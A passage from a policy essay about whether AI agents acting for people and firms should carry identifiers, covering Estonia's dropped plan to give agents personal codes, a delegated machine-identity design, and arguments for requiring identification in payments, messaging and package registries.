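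Critics objected to giving software a personal code, and the attorney Peeter P. Mõtsküla wrote that agents "need collars, not passports". Anni Lehari, who leads the government's project on agents, has since said that they will not receive personal codes and that the announcement was a communications tactic. According to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, the project would let an agent act for a person in government portals, but the person would be ultimately responsible for what it does.

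*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal account that does not represent government policy, describes one design under discussion. Each person could request a separate machine identity, linked to her own, and entrust it to whatever agents she uses. The identity would show government systems that an agent was acting, for whom and within what limits. As with shared keys, an investigator would need other records to find out which of her agents had made a mistake.

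The design builds on Estonia's existing personal code, which government registries, banks and pharmacies use to label their records. Ilves points out that knowing someone's code doesn't give a thief access to their accounts. This protects people against impersonation but not tracking, because a shared code makes records easy to combine.

### Where a requirement would be justified

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments in settings where agents can have a large effect, such as making big payments or contacting people. They don't ask for a universal requirement. Agents without an ID should still have access to services, though perhaps with a lower request limit.

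This narrower position is more convincing than the argument for identifying every agent. An agent that only reads public pages seldom does harm that requires redress, and requiring it to name its operator would expose researchers and archivists to the blocking that the EFF describes. An agent that sends money or writes to strangers can do direct harm, and the bank or mail service it uses can ask for an identifier and keep it. The insurer's agent should therefore have to name the insurer to the adjuster, who doesn't need the employee's name. The agent should have to prove an employee's authority only to systems that guard somebody's data or money, such as the claims database.

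Requiring agents to identify themselves only for payments and messages would be too narrow. The agents at RubyGems neither made payments nor sent messages when they uploaded packages that other people's software might install. A package registry has as much reason as a bank to ask who is responsible for an account. It could ask every new publisher, so it wouldn't need to work out which ones are agents.
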